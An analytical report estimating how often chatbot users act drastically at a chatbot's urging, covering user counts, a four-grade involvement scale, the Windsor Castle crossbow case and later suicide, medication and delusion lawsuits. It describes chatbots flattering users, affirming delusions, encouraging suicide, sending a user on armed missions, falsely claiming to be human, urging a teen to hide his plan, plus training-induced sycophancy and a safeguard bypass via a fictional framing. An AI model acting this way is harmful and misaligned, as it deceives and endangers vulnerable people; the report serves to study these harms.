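# How often chatbot users take drastic action at a chatbot's urging

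## What is being counted, and how many people use chatbots

Chatbots are computer programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework, office work, coding, company and advice. Since 2021, court proceedings and newspaper reports have described people who tried to kill someone, killed themselves, stopped taking medication or set off on imagined missions after a chatbot encouraged them. A few dozen cases are well known. ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, has more than a billion users a week.

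A few dozen reported cases among a billion people could mean that chatbots almost never move anyone to do anything serious, or that reporters and courts learn of only a small share of cases. Telling which is true requires estimating a rate, which is the number of cases, adjusted for those nobody reported, divided by some measure of use. That requires defining a case and counting users, and users are harder to count than the companies' announcements suggest.

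### What counts as a case

A *drastic action* is an act with serious and hard-to-reverse consequences, such as violence, suicide, stopping essential medication, leaving a job or family, or travelling on a supposed mission. A chatbot *urges* an act when it proposes the act, or when the user proposes it and the chatbot approves and encourages it. Answering a factual question is not urging, even if the answer later helps someone do harm. (Verbs like "encourage" describe the text on the screen. They carry no assumption that the program wants anything.)

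*Consequential compliance* is a drastic action that a user takes at least partly because the chatbot urged it. That cause is hard to establish. Someone who had settled on a plan weeks before opening the app might have carried it out anyway, and a chat log full of encouragement is not enough to tell whether they would have.

This report is about the rate in *undirected conversations*, those in which no company, third party or model is pursuing a plan to make the user do something. Conversations on an app designed to keep people coming back still count as undirected, because the company has a commercial aim but no plan to make users quit their medication, for example. Conversations in which the user has talked the chatbot into playing a character also count.

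Cases also differ in how much the chatbot contributed. A four-step scale sorts them, here with one invented situation carried through all four grades:

| Grade of involvement | What the chatbot did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave information on request | A user asks how long a drug stays in the blood, and the chatbot gives the number of days. |
| 2 | Agreed with a false belief | A user writes that the pharmacy is poisoning the tablets, and the chatbot replies that the suspicion makes sense. |
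| 3 | Encouraged an act the user proposed | A user writes that tonight's tablet will be the last, and the chatbot calls the decision brave. |
| 4 | Proposed the act itself | A user complains of feeling dull, and the chatbot suggests throwing the tablets away. |

Only grades 3 and 4 count as urging. This excludes some real harm, because a person whose chatbot agrees that the tablets are poison needs little further encouragement to stop taking them. But grade 2 is probably far more common than grades 3 and 4, and a count that included all three would be a poor measure of whether people do what chatbots tell them to do.

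### Why chatbots agree with their users

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers first train on enormous amounts of text to estimate which fragment of a word is likely to come next. To write a reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. If two hundred messages have treated a false belief as true, the likely continuation is another message that does the same.

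A model with only this training makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgments. Paid raters pick the better of two replies, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved. People usually approve of accurate replies, but less reliably when the user is wrong and would rather not hear it. If raters prefer the agreeable reply even slightly more often in those cases, training can turn that preference into a general habit. Researchers call this habit *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth.

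In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such training can make a model flatter users without anyone intending it.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Delusional spirals are long exchanges in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy. However, the researchers chose these logs because of the harm, and the 80% figure is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary conversations. If chatbots flatter nearly everyone, flattery alone cannot explain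 why a few people act drastically and the rest do not.

### User numbers

The five services below are the largest general assistants with published totals and the two best-known companion apps, where people talk to an invented character.

| Service | 2021 to 2023 | Latest figure | What the latest figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opened November 2022; 100 million weekly users within a year | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Weekly active users |
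| Gemini (Google) | Opened March 2023, under the name Bard | More than 1 billion (October 2026) | Monthly active users |
| Meta AI | Opened September 2023 | 1 billion (May 2025) | Monthly users across Meta's apps |
| Character.AI | Opened to the public September 2022 | More than 20 million (January 2026) | Monthly active users |
| Replika | Already open, since 2017 | More than 40 million (2025) | "Users", probably everyone who ever signed up |

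Four of the five chatbots opened to the public between September 2022 and September 2023. Only Replika was available in December 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after exchanging messages with a Replika companion. The earliest case therefore comes from a far smaller population of users than the cases of 2025 and 2026.

ChatGPT's user count is the strictest of the large ones because it is weekly. *Weekly active users* are the people or accounts that use a service at least once in a given week. A monthly count also includes someone who tried the app early in the month and never went back. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could conceivably include users of other products. However, DoNews' Chinese-language brief *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* says that Bloomberg reported in early December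 that ChatGPT itself had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying.

Google's total comes from its parent company's results for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Outside estimates are lower. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data) reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. Gemini comes built into Android phones, so part of the gap may come from what Google counts as using the app.

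The difficulty is worse with Meta AI, because the assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. When Meta announced a billion monthly users, eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* noted that it was unclear how many people had sought the chatbot out and how many had only used a feature that contained it. Meta had given no newer total by October 2026. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported that 60% more people were using the assistant each day since a rebuild, but did not give the starting number.

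The companion apps are much smaller. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI had 20 million monthly active users as of February 2025. The newer figure in the table comes from a lawsuit, not the company. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges more than 20 million monthly active users and, separately, over 180 million monthly visitors to the website. Using visitors instead of users would make the calculated rate of harm nine times too low. The company entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 with the platform still running, according to the Character.AI team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Counts for Replika differ even more. Its maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, while Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that about 2 million are active in a month.

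The figures in this column can't be added together because they mix weekly with monthly counts and sign-ups with active users. Even if every company counted the same way, someone who uses ChatGPT, Replika and Meta AI in WhatsApp would be counted three times.

ChatGPT is the only chatbot with enough weekly user figures to track over time. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying it had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and was on track for 700 million that August, four times the level of a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025) reports 800 million in October 2025, and CTV News reports 900 million in late February 2026. ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September.

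Weekly use thus grew about sevenfold between August 2024 and September 2026. If the risk per user had stayed the same, cases would have become about seven times as frequent, so an increase in news reports is not in itself evidence that chatbots have become more dangerous.

The same figures give a rough total of *user-years*. A user-year is one person using a chatbot for one year, or two people for six months each. If the number of users changed at a steady rate between the published figures, ChatGPT had about 50 million user-years in its first year, 180 million in its second, 590 million in its third and 990 million in its fourth. The total is about 1.8 billion, more than half since December 2025. The estimate is crude, particularly for 2024, but an error of a fifth either way would not matter much here.

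### One hundred cases, four denominators

Suppose ChatGPT had produced 100 cases of consequential compliance by December 2026. This number is invented to show how much the rate depends on the denominator.

| Denominator | Size | 100 cases come to |
|---|---|---|
| Present weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| User-years since launch | 1.8 billion | 1 in 18 million per year |
| Conversations, assuming five per user per week | 470 billion | 1 in 4.7 billion |
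| Weekly users who confide in the chatbot, assuming 8% | 96 million | 1 in 1 million |

The top and bottom rows compare four years of cases with a single week's users, which is convenient but slightly wrong. Counting in user-years avoids this mismatch and allows comparison with suicide or psychosis in the general population, which statisticians measure in events per person per year. The conversation row makes almost anything look safe because it includes routine requests, such as those for recipes. A case usually develops over weeks of messages, so the rate per conversation doesn't measure the risk to someone in the middle of such an exchange.

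The last row comes closest for that person, but it is also the least certain, because "confiding" has no agreed meaning. Moore and colleagues bring together several surveys. In the United States, 16% of adults said they had used AI for social companionship, and 24% reported using chatbots for mental health. In Britain, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for "emotional purposes" in a given week, which is the figure used in the table. Using 24% instead would change 1 in 1 million to roughly 1 in 3 million. Among American teenagers, 13% report using generative AI for emotional support in one survey, and 52% report regularly using AI for companionship in another. The wording of the questions probably explains most of that gap.

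The adult surveys give shares of all adults, including those who never use a chatbot, so the share among users should be higher. Anthropic's much lower estimate for its chatbot Claude, 2.9%, is a share of conversations rather than people. Someone who talks about their troubles in one of 35 conversations would count as one person in a survey, but only about 3% of their conversations would count toward an estimate like Anthropic's.

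None of these denominators separates the people whom a chatbot urged to do something from the people it did not. For that the rate has to come apart into three factors:

**rate of action = share of users in a vulnerable state × chance the chatbot urges an act × chance the user then acts**

The first factor covers people who are suicidal, psychotic, manic or deep in a delusional spiral during the period in question. OpenAI's weekly percentages, such as the 0.15% of users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, can help estimate it. A chatbot may have helped cause the person's state, as in a delusional spiral, so this factor can depend on the chatbot as well as the user.

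The second factor has to be the chance that a chatbot urges drastic action *among those vulnerable users*. An average over all conversations would probably be too low, because a chatbot's habit of agreeing does the most damage when the user's own ideas are dangerous. The third factor is the chance that a vulnerable user then acts at least partly because the chatbot urged it. This excludes people who would have done the same thing anyway.

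Different situations can produce the same rate. Say that 1% of users are vulnerable in a given year. If chatbots urge one in 1,000 of them to do something drastic, and one in 100 of those does it, the result is 1 case per 10 million users a year. If chatbots urge only one in 50,000, but half of those do it, the rate is the same. We can't tell from a count of cases whether people nearly always ignore a chatbot's urging, or often follow it but are seldom urged. The difference matters a great deal for a system built to persuade, because such a system would urge people more often on purpose, and the number who acted would then depend on how often people do what a chatbot urges.

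## The Windsor Castle intruder: what the court found

Before a case can be counted, someone has to work out what the chatbot contributed to it. In the earliest known case, a judge came close to doing that. On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old former supermarket worker, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told the officer who found him that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month exchanging messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika.

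Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. There was no trial, and he never gave evidence in court. But the sentence depended on his state of mind, which the psychiatrists disagreed about, so the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days. He also had Chail's journal, police interviews and chat messages. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge dates the events and decides between the experts, which makes the remarks a better source than any press account. He had to decide how far Chail was to blame, but he did not have to rule on whether the chatbot caused anything.

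### The plan came before the app

Chail told one psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. He wanted to give his life a purpose and to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British troops opened fire on thousands of people. Star Wars also influenced him, and he began to see himself as a Sith Lord, one of the films' villains, named Darth Chailus.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
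| Early in the year | Chail conceives the plan |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get close to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 21 December | He records a video announcing that he will assassinate the Queen |
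| 22 December | He books a train ticket to Windsor |
| 25 December | He enters the castle grounds and surrenders to police |

Chail had owned the crossbow for 23 days when he joined Replika, and before buying it he had looked for a gun on the dark web.

The early date rests partly on Chail's own word, and his accounts varied. In his journal he traced the plan back to his school days, but he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. He told another psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months and had earlier overstated the length of the planning. Hilliard was sure that Chail had told the truth about his motives for the job applications, which dates the plan to the spring at the latest. Even by his shortest account, Chail was planning by late October, more than a month before he opened the app.

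Mr Justice Hilliard found that Chail's idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness. Chail had the idea before he became psychotic (lost contact with reality), which Hilliard said happened in September at the earliest. Judging by the dates, he must also have had the idea before he started using the app.

### What the chatbot wrote

Chail and the chatbot exchanged 5,280 messages, according to evidence BreakingNews.ie reported from the hearing. That is about 230 a day. The public has seen only a small selection of them. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* says the prosecution highlighted these exchanges and shared them with journalists. They are therefore not a fair sample of the whole conversation.

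On 5 December, three days after joining, Chail wrote that he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him. "Absolutely I do," the chatbot replied. On 13 December he asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it answered that it did not think so. Four days later he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and, when he asked why, replied that it knew he was very well trained.

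Lee (2023), in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, describes two more exchanges missing from the judge's written remarks. In one, Chail asked whether he had "got to try", and the chatbot answered "you have to". In the other, it told him he could do it "even if she's at Windsor". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He booked his train ticket the same day.

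Other replies discouraged him. On 11 December the chatbot asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and Chail answered that he would probably die. It replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On 24 December he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

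The chatbot's replies don't seem to show a consistent position on the attack. Chail got admiration when he wrote about his mission and concern when he wrote about dying, so each reply was probably just an affectionate response to the message before it.

Sarai's concern may have helped stop Chail. In a police interview two months later, he said that he had been hiding in a perfect position when he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. He said he realised that his purpose was not to kill anyone and walked out to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

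There are some reasons for doubt. Chail told a nurse after his arrest that his purpose was to kill the Queen, and he repeated it in hospital the next day. But the Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow* reports that Dr Jonathan Hafferty, a psychiatrist instructed by the defence, thought Chail had expected to die before he reached the Queen, was surprised to get so far, and might never have tried to kill her. The chatbot's message had also been about saving Chail's life rather than the Queen's.

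### Three psychiatrists and a judge

Hafferty and a second psychiatrist, Dr Brown, had each been in charge of Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The third, Professor Nigel Blackwood, worked for the prosecution and had interviewed Chail for four hours.

Brown thought Chail had a first episode of psychosis around the time of the offences, with visual and auditory hallucinations. Hafferty thought Chail had gradually lost contact with reality before them. Blackwood did not think Chail had been psychotic. Chail had described four figures, three men and a woman, who had kept him company since childhood. Blackwood regarded them as fantasies that Chail could summon at will and knew to be unreal. He also found very little sign of psychosis in the chat messages, and noted that Chail had wondered whether the chatbot loved him only because of its programming.

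They split the same way on autism. Brown and Hafferty diagnosed it, though not at the severe end of the spectrum, while Blackwood saw some traits but too few for a diagnosis.

Hilliard mostly sided with the two doctors who had treated Chail. He concluded that Chail was autistic and that by Christmas Day he was psychotic. Chail believed the app put him in touch with an angel whom he would join after death, which the judge called a delusion. He still held Chail significantly responsible, because Chail had formed the plan and taken steps towards it before he was psychotic. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin at Broadmoor, and a further five on licence.

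Brown and Blackwood agreed much more about the chatbot than about the diagnoses. Brown thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought that its supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Neither said that Chail would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

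Hilliard recorded both opinions but adopted neither in his conclusions, where he mentioned Sarai only as part of Chail's delusions. He reduced the sentence for Chail's mental disorder, age, remorse, clean record and guilty plea, but not separately for the chatbot's encouragement.

### Did the chatbot cause the attempt?

This is a grade 3 case on the scale of involvement, because Chail proposed the killing and the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot's "You have to" answered a question that already contained the idea, though it reads like an order. Chail similarly told Brown that the figures he called angels, including Sarai, had never told him to assassinate the Queen and had only encouraged him.

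This was less clearly a case of consequential compliance, but some evidence suggests that the encouragement made a difference. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so no friend or relative could have objected. He bought the train ticket on the day the chatbot reassured him about going early. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". He had joined the app only three weeks before the attempt.

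The months of planning and the crossbow suggest that Chail did not act only because of the chatbot. He also recorded his video the day before he asked about going early, so he was already preparing to act. He told Blackwood that the four imagined figures also used to tell him he was on the right path, and he believed that the chatbot was the same person as the female voice he had heard since childhood. Replika may only have given him in writing the encouragement he would have heard anyway.

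Settling the question would require knowing what the man would have done that December without the app. He might have gone to Windsor the same morning, gone later, or kept practising with the crossbow and never bought a ticket. He might have chosen a different place, since his journal records Sarai telling him that his target would be at a castle. If he surrendered because of the message about living, then without the app he might have stayed in his hiding place.

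*Attacks on the British Royal Family* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) examined 23 attacks between 1778 and 1994, about one a decade. It found evidence of psychotic illness in 11 of the attackers and of other mental disorder in four more. In 1981 the teenager Marcus Sarjeant, who like Chail had applied to join the Royal Marines, fired blanks at the Queen during a parade. So people in something like Chail's state attacked the royal family long before chatbots existed. Chail could plausibly have gone ahead without a chatbot's encouragement, but such attacks are too rare to assume that he would have.

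On balance, the chatbot probably strengthened Chail's resolve but did not give him the plan. It may have led him to act sooner, and it may also have helped to end the attempt.

### The headlines

Boing Boing (2023) ran a headline saying that Chail's AI girlfriend had "ordered" him to break into the castle, but none of the published messages support this. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, wrote that AI had played a "pivotal role" in the attempt, although the judge made no such finding.

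*Incident 569* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that a Replika chatbot "urged" Chail to assassinate the Queen. That is correct if urging includes approving a user's own plan, but many readers will assume that the idea came from the chatbot. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), a machine-written summary, is closer to the evidence because it says the chatbot contributed "indirectly".

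Most news reports accurately used the word "encouraged", but they tended to omit the evidence on the other side. Melley (2023), in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, mentions that Chail had thought about the killing since adolescence, but leaves out the message about living, which The New Daily (2023) included. The Crown Prosecution Service's statement, *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*, does not mention a chatbot.

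### What one case adds to a rate

Chail's case adds at most one to the number of people who took drastic action at a chatbot's urging. Because it is uncertain whether the chatbot's urging led him to act, a careful estimate should leave his case out of the low count and include it in the high one.

Even if Chail had certainly acted at a chatbot's urging, one case would be little evidence of how often that happens. If an event happens once in a given period, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average number per period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is some 200 times the lowest. That calculation also assumes that someone fixed the period in advance and looked for every case in it, which nobody did here. Chail's messages are publicly known because he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle.

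The case also cannot show how often people act on a chatbot's encouragement. That would require knowing how many other Replika users described a violent plan, got a similar reply and did nothing. Hall (2025), who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, says in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that a great deal of harmful content appears online and little terrorism results. If the same is true of chatbots, the number of users who did nothing could be large. Hall knew of no other case in the world in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack.

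*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) points out that later attackers used chatbots for planning, but still calls Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalisation towards political violence. Even that claim seems too strong, since Chail's plan came before the chatbot. A second essay, *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025), compares Chail with John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. Of the many people who saw the film, only Hinckley shot a president. Allen expects chatbots to be more dangerous than films because they answer each user personally, which is plausible, but he gives no figures for it.

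The case is more useful for showing how to check other cases. Chail's job applications, search history and crossbow order all date from before 2 December, when the chat log begins. Someone who had only the log would see a young man join an app, call himself an assassin three days later and set off for Windsor after three weeks of encouragement. They could easily conclude that the plan began with the chatbot.

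## Reported cases from 2023 to 2026

Chail's case ended with a judge's findings on dates and motives. Most of the later cases have no such findings. On 1 December 2026, the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Most of the evidence in the later cases therefore comes from chat logs that reporters have read, complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and relatives.

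The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint, and they have a stake in the result. Edelson PC (2026), the firm behind several of the suits described below, earns its fee only if it wins. The quoted messages are probably genuine, because the company has the same chat log and could expose a made-up quotation. There is more reason to doubt that the messages are representative and that the chatbot caused the user's actions.

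A chatbot is more likely to have caused an act that would make no sense without it. People killed themselves and stopped taking medication long before chatbots existed, but a man who sets out to intercept a truck that exists only in his chat log is very unlikely to have gone without the chatbot.

### Acts the chatbot proposed

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, turned to Google's Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games while he was going through a divorce, according to his family's lawyer in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026). His father, who sued Google in March 2026, alleges the events described below.

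Gavalas began using the voice version of Gemini in August 2025. When he asked about a more expensive plan for "true AI companionship", Gemini encouraged him to upgrade. It then took on a persona he had not asked for. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the persona was named Xia, claimed to be a conscious superintelligence, called itself his wife and addressed him as "my king". Gemini also told him that federal agents were watching him.

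In late September Gemini allegedly sent him on armed missions near Miami International Airport. He drove 90 minutes to the area in tactical gear, carrying knives, to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. The plan was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. The truck never came and he gave up. He killed himself on 2 October. Angelo (2026) reports that his father accuses Gemini of convincing him to do that too.

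Google replied that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. The company said its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". Google's reply doesn't contradict the father's account, since the same conversations could include both hotline referrals and missions.

According to his father, Gavalas turned back because there was no truck, although the headline on O'Brien's report says he "resisted" the call for a mass-casualty event. We don't know whether he would have attacked a truck if one had been there. He did go there armed, as instructed, and his only reason for the trip was what Gemini had told him.

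Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created for its chat apps. An earlier stroke had impaired his thinking, and in early 2025 he began to have episodes of confusion. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the case in August 2025 from messages the family shared. The persona repeatedly told Wongbandue that it was a real woman. It offered to visit him, and when he suggested going to it instead, it gave him an address in New York, "123 Main Street".

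His family tried and failed to keep him at home. He fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later, on 28 March 2025. Meta would not comment to Reuters on the death. It said only that Big sis Billie was not, and did not claim to be, Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness the company had used for an earlier version.

Travelling to New York was a drastic step for a confused man alone at night, though it would not be for most people. The chatbot's messages gave no sign of taking his condition into account. His death was an accident, but he would not have been on his way to the train without the chatbot's invitation.

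Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, described his experience to The New York Times and gave it a log of more than 2,000 pages. Kashmir Hill reported in June 2025 that he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He had recently been through a break-up but had no history of psychosis, according to him and his mother. Over about a week, ChatGPT persuaded him that he was trapped in a false world and could escape it.

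A chatbot told a man to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have minimal contact with other people, and he did all of this. He also asked whether believing strongly enough would protect him from an act that would have killed him. The chatbot assured him that it would, but he did not attempt the act.

Torres's case is the best evidence here on what people refuse to do. Even in a week when he was changing his medication because a chatbot told him to, he did not risk his life on what it said. The chance that a user does what a chatbot urges depends on the act.

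When Torres grew suspicious, ChatGPT wrote that it had lied to him and manipulated other people in the same way. It then told him to alert OpenAI and the press, and he did. The confession is no more reliable than ChatGPT's earlier messages, since a model that agrees with its user will also agree with an accusation. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

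### Suicides after a chatbot's encouragement

In four well-known suicides, the idea of dying seems to have come from the user, so these cases are grade 3 at most. As with Chail, this also makes the cause harder to establish.

The earliest case became public in March 2023. A Belgian man in his thirties, extremely anxious about climate change, killed himself after six weeks of talking to "Eliza", a character on the app Chai. His widow showed the messages to the newspaper La Libre. He had proposed sacrificing himself if the AI would save the planet, and the chatbot went along with the idea. It asked him why he hadn't killed himself sooner if he wanted to die, and told him they would live together in paradise.

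His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. She knew him and had read the log, but she could not observe what he would have done otherwise. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company began to display help messages below discussions of risky topics. A journalist at Vice then tested the app and found it still discussed suicide in harmful detail.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. His mother's complaint quotes one of the chatbot's last messages, "come home to me as soon as possible, my love", which does not mention death. When Setzer wrote openly about suicide earlier, the chatbot told him not to talk like that, according to the part of the log that The New York Times published. The chatbot may have been continuing a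 love scene without detecting what "home" meant to him. This is the weakest of the four cases of urging, although a boy in that state could easily have taken the message as approval.

Character.AI responded by improving its detection of talk about self-harm and giving minors a different model, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She wrote only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. In January 2026 the company settled with several families, including Setzer's, on undisclosed terms, which ended the best chance of a court finding on what effect the messages had.

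The most detailed complaint comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began confiding suicidal thoughts to it in November and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively but from January gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that it told him he did not owe them survival and offered to draft a suicide note. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that the lawyers intend to prove that OpenAI rushed the model to market.

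Adam's parents allege that he told ChatGPT he wanted his family to discover what he was planning and stop him, and that it urged him to keep the plan hidden. If they quote the exchange fairly, ChatGPT did more than agree with him, because it argued against his wish to be stopped, and letting his family find out might have saved his life.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, had found information on suicide elsewhere and had got around the safeguards by claiming he was building a character.

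ChatGPT could have given Adam both the hundred referrals and the encouragement, since by the complaint's count its messages mentioned suicide 1,275 times. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's point about Adam's history matters more to a count of cases, because it bears on what he might have done without ChatGPT. But that history does not show he would have done the same without the encouragement, which may be what leads a person with suicidal thoughts to act.

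Zane Shamblin, 23, had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he killed himself in July 2025. CNN read the messages from his last night, in which he told ChatGPT what he was about to do. "You're not rushing, you're just ready," it wrote, and later, "rest easy, king, you did good." It gave him a crisis number only after about four and a half hours. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since trained ChatGPT to recognise distress better and guide people towards help.

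Shamblin's log is the plainest published example of grade 3, because its messages need no interpretation. In them, ChatGPT approved of his decision over several hours, when a friend on the phone would have tried to keep him alive. But he had made his preparations before the conversation began, and the log cannot establish that he would have survived the night if ChatGPT had stayed silent.

### A plan for stopping medication

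Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Chinese citizen living in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and felt her medication slowed her thinking. She was lonely and had lost her job. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that her ChatGPT use in 2025 exceeded 1,500 messages a week.

Wan asked how to lower her dose. ChatGPT encouraged her, drew up a schedule to reduce it to zero over several weeks, and reassured her about warning signs along the way. Doctors told the newspaper that this was unsafe and could cause seizures. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a known risk of the disease that rises when seizures are poorly controlled. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT was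 in effect practising medicine without a licence.

This case is grade 3 because Wan raised the idea of stopping her medication. She might have stopped anyway, since patients often stop a drug because they dislike how it makes them feel. But she used the chatbot's schedule to do it, which makes the link between the chatbot and the act stronger than in the suicides. The drastic action was stopping the medication, so the case would count even if she had lived. Whether the tapering caused her death is a separate medical question.

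Her case also resembles ordinary use more than the others do. She had a practical question about a side effect, of the kind many people ask chatbots. She was not in love with a persona and did not imagine that agents were pursuing her.

### False beliefs, without a published instruction

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He believed she was plotting against him. ChatGPT affirmed his fear that she had put drugs in the air vents of his car and told him that a receipt from a Chinese restaurant contained symbols linking her to a demon. Much of this is public because he posted videos of the conversations.

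Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the user's delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). The messages he posted contain no discussion of killing her, and the estate said OpenAI had refused to hand over the complete log. OpenAI said it would review the complaint. On the public evidence this case is grade 2, so it is not counted as urging, although it is the only main case here in which the user killed someone else.

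In a similar case that reached a criminal court, a man in Maine killed his wife in February 2025. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine. The testimony did not establish that the delusion came from ChatGPT.

Over three weeks and about 300 hours in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. On its advice, he wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them. He recovered from the delusion after putting his theory to Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. Brooks gave his chat log to The New York Times.

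ChatGPT proposed that Brooks email officials, and he did. Emailing officials is embarrassing at worst, so the case falls short of drastic action, and its grade of 2 in the table below is for the belief. Brooks later sued OpenAI over the damage to his life and mental health. OpenAI had told the newspaper that it was working to improve the model's behaviour with advice from mental health experts.

Far less is publicly known about a 29-year-old woman from Alabama who killed herself in June 2025. According to press accounts, ChatGPT had convinced her that she was a prophet. Her case is also grade 2, unless it emerges that the chatbot told her to act on that belief.

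### Newer lawsuits

Several complaints filed in 2026 would add to these cases if their allegations are true. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a man with bipolar disorder who survived the attempt and says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns several hundred messages about an illness, including an assurance that the patient's routine was "exactly what’s buying your future".

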